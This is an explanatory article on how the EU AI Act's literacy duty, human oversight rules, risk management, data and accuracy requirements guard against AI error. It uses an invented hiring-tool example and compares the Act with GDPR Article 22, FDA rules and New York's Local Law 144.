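# AI literacy duties and human oversight requirements as safeguards against AI error

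## What the AI Act asks of people and what it asks of systems

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its requirements for an AI system depend mostly on how much harm the system could do in its intended use. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview for the general public, describes four levels of risk. The law bans a few practices, such as social scoring, sets detailed requirements for high-risk systems, requires transparency about some others, and places few or no requirements on most AI. One reason the Commission gives for the law is that people often cannot find out why an AI system produced a given result, which makes it hard to tell whether someone was treated unfairly, for example in a hiring decision.

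Some of that unfairness is AI error, meaning an output that is wrong or unlawful for the case at hand, such as the rejection of a qualified applicant. The Act protects against such errors in two ways. It relies on people, in that staff should understand the AI they use and trained overseers should be able to overrule a high-risk system. It also relies on the system's accuracy, the quality of its data and its designers' removal of risks before anyone uses it. Deciding whether a human check is good enough for a particular system means deciding how much of the protection should depend on people.

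### Providers, deployers and high-risk systems

A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for professional purposes. Both definitions come from Article 3 of the Act. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a mark-up of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, reproduces that article with the changes of July 2026. A company that builds an AI tool for its own use is both a provider and a deployer, while someone who asks a chatbot for recipes at home is neither.

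The AI Act sets its strictest design and use requirements for high-risk systems. Under Article 6, a system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by the EU product laws in Annex I, such as a medical device or a lift, if that product needs a third-party assessment before sale. Or its intended use may appear in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses that includes marking exams and border control. Annex III also covers recruitment systems that filter job applications and evaluate candidates, so a hiring tool is normally high-risk, although Article 6 has exceptions.

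Suppose an employer (the deployer) buys a hiring tool from a software company (the provider). Every month the tool recommends whether to invite each of 1,000 applicants to an interview, and 100 of those recommendations (10 per cent) are wrong. One reviewer in the personnel department checks the recommendations before they take effect. The tool and all the numbers are invented for illustration.

The reviewer cannot know in advance which 100 recommendations are wrong. Some would reject qualified applicants, and others would invite unqualified ones to interview. Wrongful rejections are harder to discover later, because a rejected applicant never reaches the interview where someone might notice the mistake. Two rates measure the reviewer's performance. The catch rate is the share of the 100 errors that the reviewer corrects. The false override rate is the share of the 900 correct recommendations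 that the reviewer changes.

### The duties, sorted by how someone meets them

Seven articles of the Act matter most for a tool like this one. The Act does not group its duties under "people" and "systems", so the grouping below is based on how each duty is fulfilled. A duty is a requirement on people if human competence or attention fulfils it, and a requirement on the system if its design and testing fulfil it.

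| Kind of safeguard | Article | Who must act | The duty in brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement on people | 4, AI literacy | Provider and deployer | Support the AI knowledge and skills of staff |
| Requirement on people | 26, assignment of overseers | Deployer | Give oversight to people with competence, training, authority and support |
| Requirement on the system | 9, risk management | Provider | Find risks and reduce them, through design where feasible |
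| Requirement on the system | 10, data | Provider | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data |
| Requirement on the system | 13, transparency | Provider | Make outputs interpretable and disclose limitations |
| Requirement on the system | 15, accuracy and robustness | Provider | Reach an appropriate level and declare it |
| Both | 14, human oversight | Provider, with some measures left to the deployer | Build a system that people can effectively oversee |

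The literacy duty is the broadest, since it applies to AI systems of every risk level, while the other six rows concern only high-risk systems. The division between people and systems is also slightly imprecise. Article 13 is a design requirement, but its instructions for use help only if someone reads them. Article 26 requires the employer to assign overseers, but also makes it responsible for the relevance of the data it feeds into the tool, as far as it controls those data.

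Article 14 needs its own row because it is formally a requirement on the system, like Articles 9, 10, 13 and 15 in the same section of the Act, but can also involve measures carried out by people. The European Commission's *Article 14* first requires providers to design a high-risk system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Because an interface cannot correct errors by itself, the third paragraph provides for both measures that the provider builds into the system and measures that the provider identifies for the deployer to carry out. A provider may need one or both types.

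In the hiring tool, a button for overriding a recommendation and a display of the grounds for each rejection would be built-in measures. A rule that somebody rereads every rejection before the letter goes out would be a measure for the employer. Article 13 requires the software company to describe its oversight measures in the instructions for use, and Article 26 requires the employer to follow those instructions and find a suitable person to do the rereading. A failure by either party undermines the check. A reviewer who cannot see why the tool recommended a "no" has little basis for judging the recommendation, even with good training, and an override button is of no use to a junior employee who may not press it without asking.

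Under Article 14(2), human oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks, in particular those that persist after the provider has applied the other requirements. The law therefore places the reviewer after the design work, to deal with the risks that remain.

### What AI literacy means, and whom it covers

Article 3(56) defines AI literacy as the "skills, knowledge and understanding" with which people can deploy AI systems in an informed way and become aware of their opportunities, risks and possible harm. The definition includes no measure of whether a person can spot a wrong output, and since July 2026 Article 4 has expressly provided that organisations need not guarantee any individual's level of literacy. An employer can therefore comply with the literacy duty without knowing what share of wrong outputs its reviewer catches.

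The definition covers providers, deployers and "affected persons", which would include the job applicants. The duty in Article 4 is narrower, covering only staff and others who deal with the operation and use of AI systems on the organisation's behalf. The employer therefore does not have to train the applicants, though it has to consider who they are when it decides what its staff should learn. *AI literacy*, guidance from the German network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, counts contractors and service providers among those others, so the duty would cover an outside recruiter who screens applications for the employer as well as a reviewer on its staff. The guidance also applies the duty to organisations of any size and in any sector, and to general-purpose systems such as chatbots.

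### Automation bias and its two kinds of error

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation too readily, including when it is wrong. Article 14(4)(b) describes it as the possible tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying on the output" of a high-risk system. The provider must supply the system in a way that lets overseers remain aware of this tendency, especially when the system gives recommendations for people to decide on, which is all the hiring tool does. This is a modest requirement, because a reviewer may know that people defer to machines and still defer.

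Psychologists had defined automation bias more exactly long before the Act. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of automated advice in hiring, quotes the definition by Mosier and colleagues, which separates two errors. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong directive or recommendation. In an omission error, a person fails to notice a problem because the system failed to detect it. The phrase in Article 14 about relying on "the output" fits commission errors well, but it fits omission errors less well because the system produced no warning. The neighbouring point (a), on detecting anomalies and unexpected performance, probably covers those.

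If the hiring tool recommends a "no" for a qualified welder because it cannot read a foreign certificate, and the reviewer agrees, the reviewer makes a commission error. If the tool should also flag expired licences but misses one and recommends a "yes", a reviewer who does not look at the licence because no flag appeared makes an omission error. The two types overlap somewhat when recommendations are yes-or-no, as a wrong "yes" is both bad advice and a missing warning. The distinction still matters for how the employer organises the work, because a reviewer who opens only the rejections, or only the flagged files, will never see an unqualified applicant whom the tool passed without a flag.

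Both errors are familiar in hospitals. *Deciding with the machine*, an article on clinical judgment in nursing, describes a novice nurse who delays reporting a patient's slow deterioration because the system had flagged nothing. It also describes a nurse who, after weeks of false sepsis alarms, dismisses each new alert by reflex. The second nurse's problem is the opposite of automation bias. A personnel officer with the same habit would produce false overrides, or might stop reading the tool's warnings. Both scenes are illustrations and include no measurements.

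*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment in which participants prescribed drugs with or without computerised alerts. Correct decision support reduced prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect decision support increased them by 86.6%. When the system failed to give a needed alert, participants missed 28.7% more errors than participants without the system, and this effect held at every level of task complexity. Participants also acted on false alerts. Omission errors were 13.5% more frequent than errors from following false alerts, but the difference was statistically significant only when a simple task came with interruptions, which is too little evidence to rank one kind above the other.

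The comparison with unaided participants is relevant to the hiring tool, at least as a warning. In the experiment, people who had wrong advice, or a misleading absence of advice, did worse than people who had no system. Skill at unaided work is therefore a poor guide to how many of a system's errors a person will catch. The employer's reviewer may recognise most qualified welders when working alone and still miss many of those whom the tool wrongly rejects. The experiment's percentages apply to drug prescribing and should not be used for recruitment.

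### When the duties apply

The literacy duty has applied since 2 February 2025. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the duty's wording with effect from 27 July 2026. Enforcement started on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

The duties for high-risk systems, including human oversight, apply later. They apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems such as the hiring tool, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products. The same amending regulation postponed them from 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027 respectively. In recital 40, the European Union attributed the delay to late technical standards and other guidance, and to member states being slow to set up the competent authorities.

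Harmonised standards turn a phrase like "appropriate level of accuracy" into something an engineer can test. They are European technical standards that give those who follow them a presumption of compliance once the Official Journal of the EU has cited them. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note with updates to October 2026, describes the delay in producing them. The Commission asked the European standards bodies for the high-risk standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management for organisations that provide AI systems, and were still working on the rest.

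Some high-risk systems will remain outside the Act's oversight requirements well beyond 2027. Article 111(2), as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, applies the high-risk rules to a system already on the market or in service before the relevant start date only if its design changes significantly on or after that date. Recital 39 of the amending regulation extends this exemption to later units of the same type and model, as long as the design stays the same. An employer could therefore buy a hiring tool in 2029 that Article 14 has never covered, because the provider sold the first copy in 2027 and has not significantly changed the design since. For systems intended for use by public authorities, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. A buyer who wants to rely on the Act's oversight requirements should therefore ask when the tool first reached the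 EU market and what has changed in it since.

As of December 2026, the oversight duty has been enacted but does not yet apply to anyone. No authority can yet fine an employer for assigning an untrained reviewer in breach of Article 26. There is also no record of how well oversight works under Article 14, so the evidence has to come from other sources.

Experiments are one source, and some of them are close to the hiring tool. *Check the box!* studies automation bias in AI-based personnel selection. Its hypothesis that people who know about possible errors will verify more is based on earlier findings that people who encountered a system's errors during training later checked its output more. Such experiments can directly measure the share of errors people catch, which hardly any employer does. But their participants usually haven't been doing the job for months and don't have a manager waiting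 for the shortlist.

The other source is an older law, the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018 and which the AI Act leaves in place. It restricts decisions about people that rest solely on automated processing, so regulators and courts have already had to judge whether a human check was genuine. They usually asked whether a person had taken a real part in the decision, which doesn't show how many errors that person would have caught. A reviewer can take a real part in 1,000 decisions, 100 of them wrong, and still miss most of the mistakes.

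## Classifying the system and what a human reviewer changes

The oversight duties cover only high-risk systems, so classifying the system comes before any question about the reviewer. In their legal analysis *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) cite a Commission estimate that 5 to 15 per cent of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk. For the rest, accuracy and checking are mostly up to the companies that sell and use the systems.

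The most detailed official guidance on classification is still a draft. The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May 2026, missing the 2 February deadline in Article 6(5). The consultation closed on 23 July. Secure Privacy, a vendor of compliance software, reports that the Commission promised a final version by the end of 2026, and none had appeared by early December. The guidelines will not be binding even when final, because only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but their examples are the best available guide to how an authority would view a borderline system.

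### The two routes to high-risk status

The amendment of July 2026 narrowed the product route through Annex I. Software that serves only user assistance, performance, convenience or quality control no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. In a lift, a program that stops the doors from closing on a passenger would count, but one that shortens waiting times probably would not.

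The Annex III route covers listed uses in eight areas, such as employment and education. A system falls under it if its intended purpose includes a listed use, and the provider sets that purpose through its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The European Commission's draft treats human involvement as irrelevant at this step, because a person who checks the output does not change what the system is for. It also treats several modules as one system if together they materially influence a decision about an individual.

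### The exemption in Article 6(3)

Article 6(3) exempts a system with a use listed in Annex III from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The exemption does not cover Annex I products. It applies if the system meets any one of four conditions, which the table lists with examples from the European Commission's draft.

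| Condition | An example that meets it | An example that does not |
|---|---|---|
| (a) The system performs a narrow procedural task | Scheduling job interviews | Ranking documents, or marking them "useful" or "less useful" |
| (b) It improves the result of a completed human activity | Flagging ambiguous wording in an exam that a teacher has written | Proposing a substantially different decision |
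| (c) It detects decision-making patterns or deviations from them, and is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review | Flagging unusual grades for an assessor to investigate | Deriving criteria from past decisions and proposing a new assessment |
| (d) It performs a task preparatory to an assessment | Putting the information in CVs into a searchable database | Recommending an outcome in the case at hand |

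The draft reads these conditions narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. It also says a system that meets any one condition needs no further assessment of its risk, even though some risk may remain.

A system covered by Annex III is always high-risk if it profiles people, even if it meets any of the four conditions. The Act takes its definition of profiling from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which defines it as automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as their reliability or performance at work. Predicting from a CV how well someone would do a job is profiling, but sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling.

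The provider decides whether the exemption applies, and no authority reviews the decision before the system goes on sale. The provider must document its assessment beforehand and hand it over if an authority asks. According to the European Commission, the document should describe the intended purpose, identify the listed use and the condition that applies, and explain why the system does no profiling.

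The provider must also register the exempted system in an EU database. According to a summary on IPEX, an information exchange among EU parliaments, the Commission's original proposal for the amendment aimed to reduce that burden. The registration duty in Article 49(2) survived, so a buyer can usually look up whether a provider has relied on the exemption. Entries for law enforcement, migration and biometrics are in a section closed to the public. An authority that disagrees with the provider can require the provider to meet the high-risk requirements, and can fine it if it misclassified the system to avoid them.

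### Three systems classified

The hiring tool is high-risk, whether it ranks CVs or gives yes-or-no recommendations. Annex III lists the evaluation of candidates as a high-risk use. The exemption does not apply because the tool profiles applicants by evaluating personal aspects of them from their personal data. Having a reviewer in the personnel department does not change the classification. In a very similar example from the European Commission, a matching tool is high-risk even though recruiters may review and override its rankings, because the rankings are a primary input to the decision. In another example, human review of a background-check tool's output is "formally part of the process", but in practice the output heavily influences who advances.

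If the same employer also uses a chatbot to write letters to applicants after a person has decided whom to invite, the chatbot is not evaluating anyone. The draft exempts a system that sends personalised acknowledgements of applications, as a narrow procedural task, and a chatbot that puts an existing decision into words seems no riskier in law. It can still harm applicants, for example by putting the wrong name on a rejection. The Act sets no level of accuracy that would make this unlikely, so most of the protection comes from whoever reads the letter before it goes out.

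The chatbot is harder to classify because it can do other things. If its provider markets it for almost any task and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat its intended purpose as including them, especially where they are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising suggests otherwise. Read literally, this could make many general chatbots high-risk, and it is one of the passages to check when the final version appears. If the employer uses a chatbot that was not high-risk to choose between applicants, it may have changed the chatbot's intended purpose and could then take on the obligations of a provider under Article 25.

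The third system compares each teacher's grades with their past pattern and flags departures. Grading that counts towards a final result is a listed use, but the European Commission exempts such a tool under condition (c) if a human assessor investigates the flags and the tool changes no grade by itself. In a similar example, a tool that looks for inconsistent hiring decisions loses the exemption because it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, which is profiling. A grading tool that builds up a record of a named teacher comes close to doing the same. If its provider also intends it to appraise teachers, the tool falls under a second listed use, the monitoring and evaluation of workers, and is hard to defend as exempt.

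### Where a human check lightens the rules

A provider cannot avoid the high-risk classification by writing "a human must approve every output" into the instructions. The European Commission accepts human involvement only as evidence about the system's task, for example that it merely prepares or refines what a person does. Condition (c) goes further than the other three by allowing a tool's findings to influence or even replace an earlier human assessment, as long as a proper human review comes in between. Under the draft, a proper review must be meaningful and comprehensive. The reviewer has to consider the material behind the original assessment together with the tool's result, and the tool has to provide information about the discrepancy as well as flag it.

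If the grading tool qualifies for the exemption, its provider has no duty under the Act to test its accuracy, examine its data for bias or design an interface for oversight, and the school has no duty under Article 26 to assign a competent and trained reviewer. This is odd, because the exemption depends on a review whose quality no other part of the Act ensures. The registration and documentation duties still apply, as do the list of banned practices, the literacy duty and the transparency rules in Article 50. Under those transparency rules, people must be told that they are dealing with an AI system unless this is obvious, and providers must mark synthetic content so that software can detect it, but neither rule requires anyone to check whether an output is right.

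Human involvement also affects a few other rules in the amended Act, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke. Publishers of AI-generated text on matters of public interest normally have to disclose its origin, but not if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. Article 5 bans systems that predict crimes by individuals solely from profiling, but not systems that support a human assessment already based on verifiable facts. When deciding whether to add a use to Annex III, the Commission considers, among other factors, whether a human can override the system.

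Laux and Ruschemeier object that the exemption ignores automation bias. People can still over-rely on a system that only "supports" a decision, and Article 6(3) sets no standard for the human decision-maker's role or for proving that the system did not sway them. Article 14 does address over-reliance, but only for high-risk systems, so a provider that judges its own system exempt also avoids the provision that might have exposed the problem. They propose requiring the provider to refer to the automation-bias duty in Article 14(4)(b) in its self-assessment, and allowing the exemption only if it has checked those safeguards. They say that whether this would adequately address the risk is an open empirical question.

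The draft guidelines, published ten months after their article, partly address this by defining some of what "proper" means. The provider still has to judge whether a review is proper, and the guidelines include no test of whether the reviewer rejects a wrong flag.

There is still a reasonable case for keeping the exemption. The European Commission describes it as a way to keep classification proportionate to each case. An interview scheduler has little to do with automation bias, and applying all the high-risk requirements to it would add cost but hardly any protection. The grading tool is a harder case, but the teacher has already graded the work before the tool produces anything. If the tool misses an unfair grade, the pupil is no worse off than without it, unless the school has dropped its other checks because it trusts the tool. The obvious danger is that the tool wrongly flags a grade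 and the assessor changes it. Heavy requirements might also discourage schools from using a tool that finds human mistakes.

The objection is therefore strongest against condition (c), and perhaps against preparatory tools whose output shapes what the decision-maker sees. The proposed remedy would impose little burden there, but it might not achieve much, since a provider could record that it has warned users about automation bias without finding out whether the warning works.

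### Decisions based "solely" on automated processing

The employer has to apply the GDPR's own threshold separately. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, including profiling, if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Court of Justice treats this as a prohibition in principle. The exceptions are decisions necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention and contest the decision.

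In December 2023, the Court greatly limited the use of a person at the end of the process to avoid Article 22, which covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The case (C-634/21) concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt. A lender had refused credit to an applicant after receiving such a score. SCHUFA argued that the lender made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract. It was concerned that counting only the lender's act would leave a gap in protection, because the agency that produced the score would fall outside Article 22 and the lender would usually be unable to explain a calculation it had not made.

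Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that complying with the AI Act's oversight rules does not keep a decision outside Article 22. They read the ruling to mean that a decision resting decisively on the score can be automated even if the official who makes it has real power to decide. The hiring tool differs somewhat from the SCHUFA facts, because the employer runs the tool itself instead of buying scores from an agency, but the reasoning probably still applies. If the reviewer almost always follows the tool's recommendation because the tool made it, the recommendation is in substance the decision.

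The agreement rate alone cannot prove this. In the illustrative example, a reviewer who corrected all 100 errors and changed nothing else would still agree with the tool 900 times out of 1,000, compared with 1,000 times for one who approved everything unread. An employer that wants to stay outside Article 22 needs evidence of how the reviewer reached the decisions, such as what else they read.

Whether Article 22 of the GDPR applies can also change over time. The provider fixes the system's classification under the AI Act before sale by stating its purpose, but Article 22 depends on what the employer's staff do. The same tool could fall outside Article 22 in a quiet month and come within it during a hiring rush, if staff no longer have time to review its output properly.

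Later case law has expanded applicants' rights without loosening the test. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, the Court held that a person subject to an automated decision can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The AI amendment of July 2026 did not change the GDPR. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a separate bill that would reword Article 22, partly to clarify that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could also have made it. An employer planning to rely on the contract exception should check the bill's progress.

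### Two American rules on the same pattern

United States law on clinical software gives more weight to human review than the AI Act does. Under a 2016 amendment to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, some software that gives recommendations to health professionals is not a medical device, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not regulate it as one. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, and it must let the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that the professional is not meant to rely primarily on the recommendation.

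Under the FDA's guidance, the software or its labelling should explain the inputs, logic and evidence in terms the user can follow. Software for time-critical decisions fails the test because the clinician has no time for a review. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its approach to software that gives a single recommendation. It does not intend to enforce the device rules for such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

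This rule is stricter than the AI Act's exemption about what the reviewer must be able to see, but it can exempt a tool from device regulation even if the tool recommends a treatment for a particular patient. In the EU, a specific recommendation rules out the preparatory-task exemption. The American test concerns whether the clinician could review the basis for the recommendation, so the software's status stays the same even if the clinician never reads it. The prescribing experiment described earlier, in which wrong advice increased errors, gives some reason to worry about that.

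New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers automated tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions in hiring and promotion. An employer that uses one must have an independent bias audit from the past year, publish a summary of it and notify candidates. Under the city's rules, a tool meets that standard only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other factors, including human judgement.

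The employer in the running example could therefore avoid the audit in New York by giving the tool's recommendation the same weight as the reviewer's own reading of the application. In the EU the tool would remain high-risk, since the European Commission considers it enough that an evaluation "appreciably influences" the decision. Under Article 22 the result would depend on whether the reviewer really gave the two equal weight.

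Researchers and auditors have found little public evidence of compliance with the New York law. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues examined 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates. They could not tell how many of the others had broken the law, because an employer that decides its tool does not "substantially assist" has nothing to publish. The New York State Comptroller criticised the law's enforcement in a December 2025 audit. The city agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. New York keeps no register of tools that employers have judged to be outside the law, so an outsider cannot easily tell an employer whose reviewers meaningfully influence decisions from one that has ignored the rule.

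## What must be built into a high-risk system first

Before anyone chooses a reviewer, the provider of a high-risk system must set up a risk management system under Article 9. This is a continuous process for finding, estimating and reducing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the AI system's life. It must cover normal use and any misuse the provider can reasonably foresee, such as an employer sending out the hiring tool's rejections unread. Once the AI system is on sale, the provider must also take account of what it learns from real use.

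### The order of measures

Article 9(5), in the amended text reproduced by Osborne Clarke, lists three kinds of measure. The provider must eliminate or reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible through adequate design and development". Where appropriate, it must mitigate and control risks that "cannot be eliminated". It must also give deployers the information required by Article 13 and, where appropriate, training. Because mitigation and control apply only to risks that cannot be eliminated, the provider has to try elimination first, although the article does not expressly rank the measures.

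The sequence comes from product-safety engineering. ISO 12100, the general standard on machine safety, requires designers to first remove hazards through inherently safe design, then add guards and other protective devices, and only then warn users about any remaining danger. ISO 14971, the equivalent for medical devices, follows the same order. Its last step is safety information and, where appropriate, training for users, which is very close to the wording of Article 9(5). Warnings come last because, unlike a guard on a saw, they protect only the users who read and remember them.

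CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft European standard, also rests on established principles of product safety. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC sent it out for comment in May 2026. It has a clause on the "hierarchy of risk control" and takes some of its vocabulary from ISO 14971.

The comparison with machines is weaker for a hiring tool. An engineer can measure the distance between a hand and a blade, but whether a rejection is unlawful may depend on the job, the applicant and national law. The draft has a separate annex on fundamental rights, partly because protection of those rights varies. The order still makes sense for errors with a known technical cause, such as the tool's failure to read foreign certificates.

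Human review fits best among the measures for mitigation and control, but it can also depend on the design, which includes the reviewer's screen, and on the last step, which includes the reviewer's training.

### How far a reviewer can make up for a poor system

Article 14(2) aims oversight "in particular" at risks that persist despite the other requirements. Together with Article 9(5), this means a provider cannot rely on human oversight to handle a fault it could fix. Suppose the software company knows that its tool misreads foreign certificates and could fix the fault, but instead writes "check foreign certificates by hand" in the instructions. It has skipped the first step, fixing the design, and a good override button does not make up for that, because Article 8 requires the provider to meet the design requirements as well as the oversight requirement.

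The text is less strict about less obvious cases. "In particular" does not mean "only", so oversight may also cover risks that better design could have reduced. The Act does not define "technically feasible", and the phrase does not mention cost, which suggests that an expensive fix can still be feasible. But Article 9(3) limits the whole process to risks the provider can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through development, design or technical information, and Article 9(4) refers to an "appropriate balance" between measures. Providers will probably argue that both provisions let them take cost into account.

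The remaining risk must also be acceptable, but the provider is the first to judge whether it is. For most Annex III systems, including the hiring tool, the provider also carries out the official compliance assessment without an outside body.

The most defensible reading is that a provider may not use a human reviewer in place of a design fix it could reasonably make. If no such fix exists, the provider may still sell a system that makes many errors, as long as it can justify the remaining risk, and it may count the reviewer as part of that justification. This leaves a gap, because a provider could assume without measuring that reviewers will catch most errors.

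Article 9(5) narrows the gap a little by requiring the provider, when reducing risks related to use, to consider the knowledge, experience and training it can expect of the deployer, and the likely context of use. The software company should therefore plan for the reviewer its customers will probably have, who may be one personnel officer with 1,000 files a month. No court has yet decided how far a provider may rely on such a reviewer.

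### Data that fit the people concerned

Article 10 requires the data used to train, tune and test a system to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. The data must also have suitable statistical properties for the people the system will be used on, and reflect the place and setting of use as far as the intended purpose requires. A hiring tool trained on applications from one country may therefore not meet these requirements if it is intended for employers elsewhere.

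The provider must look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take measures to prevent and reduce them. It must also identify gaps in the data. If the training set contains almost no foreign welding certificates, the software company should find that out before anyone uses the system to assess applicants.

Checking for bias can require sensitive data, such as ethnic origin or health, which data protection law normally restricts. The new Article 4a allows providers of high-risk systems to use such data in exceptional cases. The use must be strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and other data, including synthetic data, must not be enough for the purpose. Providers must limit access to the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The July 2026 amendment extended this permission to deployers, so the employer could run a similar check on its own applicants,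 although Article 4a does not require it to.

If a system does not involve training a model, the data rules apply only to the test data. This may matter for hiring tools built on another company's language model. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) consider one that uses the model without further training. Their questions on Article 10 concern the test data, for example whether the data represent real use, which languages the tool supports and how the provider checked any translation. A company that tests only on tidy, native-language CVs could get excellent results that poorly predict how the tool will perform for its customers.

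### Accuracy figures and what they can hide

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout their lives, but it doesn't set a numerical threshold. The Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, but the provider chooses the metric and the level. Under Article 9(8), the provider must define its metrics and thresholds in advance and test the system against them before sale.

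The provider must state the system's level of accuracy, and the metric used to measure it, in the instructions for use. Article 13 also requires the instructions to describe known circumstances that could affect accuracy or create risks. "When appropriate", the instructions must give the system's performance for particular groups and specify what input data it needs. Where applicable, they must explain how to interpret the output.

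A single accuracy figure can mislead the employer. In the illustrative example, the tool gets 900 of 1,000 recommendations right, so the provider could declare an accuracy of 90 per cent. Suppose that 300 of the applicants are qualified. The tool turns away more than a quarter of them if 80 of the 100 errors are wrongful rejections, but only about 7 per cent if 20 are. Even a tool that rejected every applicant would be 70 per cent accurate.

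A tool's average accuracy can also be much higher than its accuracy for a particular group. Suppose that 80 of the 1,000 applicants hold foreign certificates and the tool is wrong about 40 of them. Its accuracy is 50 per cent for this group and about 93 per cent for everyone else. The employer needs both figures to decide where its reviewer should spend time. A provider that knew of this difference would struggle to argue that reporting separate figures was not "appropriate".

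There are good reasons for the law not to set an accuracy threshold. A hiring tool and a system that controls a lift need different levels of accuracy, and a fixed threshold would soon be out of date. Article 8 still requires providers to take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art, which CEN-CENELEC's draft defines as generally accepted good practice, not necessarily including the latest experimental research. If comparable hiring tools made half as many errors as a provider's tool, an authority could reasonably ask why that tool was good enough. But the authority would need comparable figures, which may not exist if providers choose their own metrics and test data.

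Article 15 also requires providers of systems that continue to learn after sale to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs. For example, a hiring tool might learn from the employer's final decisions. If a reviewer lets a wrongful rejection through, the tool may learn to treat it as correct, so weak human review can make the system worse.

### The state of the standards

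Harmonised standards are voluntary for providers, and so far only EN 18286, on quality management, is available. It took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains that it covers a provider's quality management system in any sector. Because the standard concerns how a provider organises its work, following it does not show that a hiring tool is accurate.

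Most of the others come from JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal, lists the main projects as of July 2026. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft European standard.

| Subject | Document | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Harmonised standard since October 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Draft, sent out for comment in May 2026 |
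| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | In development |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | In development |
| Data sets | prEN 18284 | In development |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | In development |
| Accuracy | prEN 18281, for computer vision only | In development |

Accuracy seems the least settled subject. An earlier sheet from Portail Qualité listed a general draft on accuracy and robustness as part 2 of the 18229 series. By July, part 2 was about transparency, and no general accuracy standard appeared among the main projects. The international committee on AI is working on methods for evaluating language systems and for measuring how well AI classifies or recommends. These methods would be more useful for a hiring tool than a standard on computer vision.

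The finished standards may also give buyers less certainty than they hope for. The draft standard on risk management requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify an acceptable level, so two companies could follow the same procedure and accept very different numbers of wrongful rejections. A written procedure is still useful because a buyer or an authority can check which criteria the provider set and whether it followed them.

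The standards bodies have tried to speed up. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a decision that lets certain drafts skip the final vote if the public consultation has a positive result. The committee then deals with the comments in the next version of the standard, so the first version may contain faults that somebody has already pointed out. Outsiders have also found the process hard to follow, and in November 2026 the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness.

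In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) argues that the underlying problem is the Act itself, because it demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the 2026 amendment mainly bought time. Her criticism has some force as long as providers must plan for requirements whose technical meaning is unsettled. But relaxing the requirements on systems would leave more errors for reviewers to catch, unless providers improved their systems anyway.

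Until more standards appear, a provider has to work out for itself how to comply. Article 17 requires it to document how it meets the requirements that harmonised standards do not cover. A buyer in 2027 may learn more from that document than from a quality management certificate.

### Where product law can replace these requirements

The new Article 2(13) applies to the product route, for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. It allows limits on specific requirements in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 where EU product law already gives equivalent or higher protection, provided the overall level of protection does not fall. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which systems and requirements this affects, so manufacturers cannot decide for themselves that product law gives enough protection.

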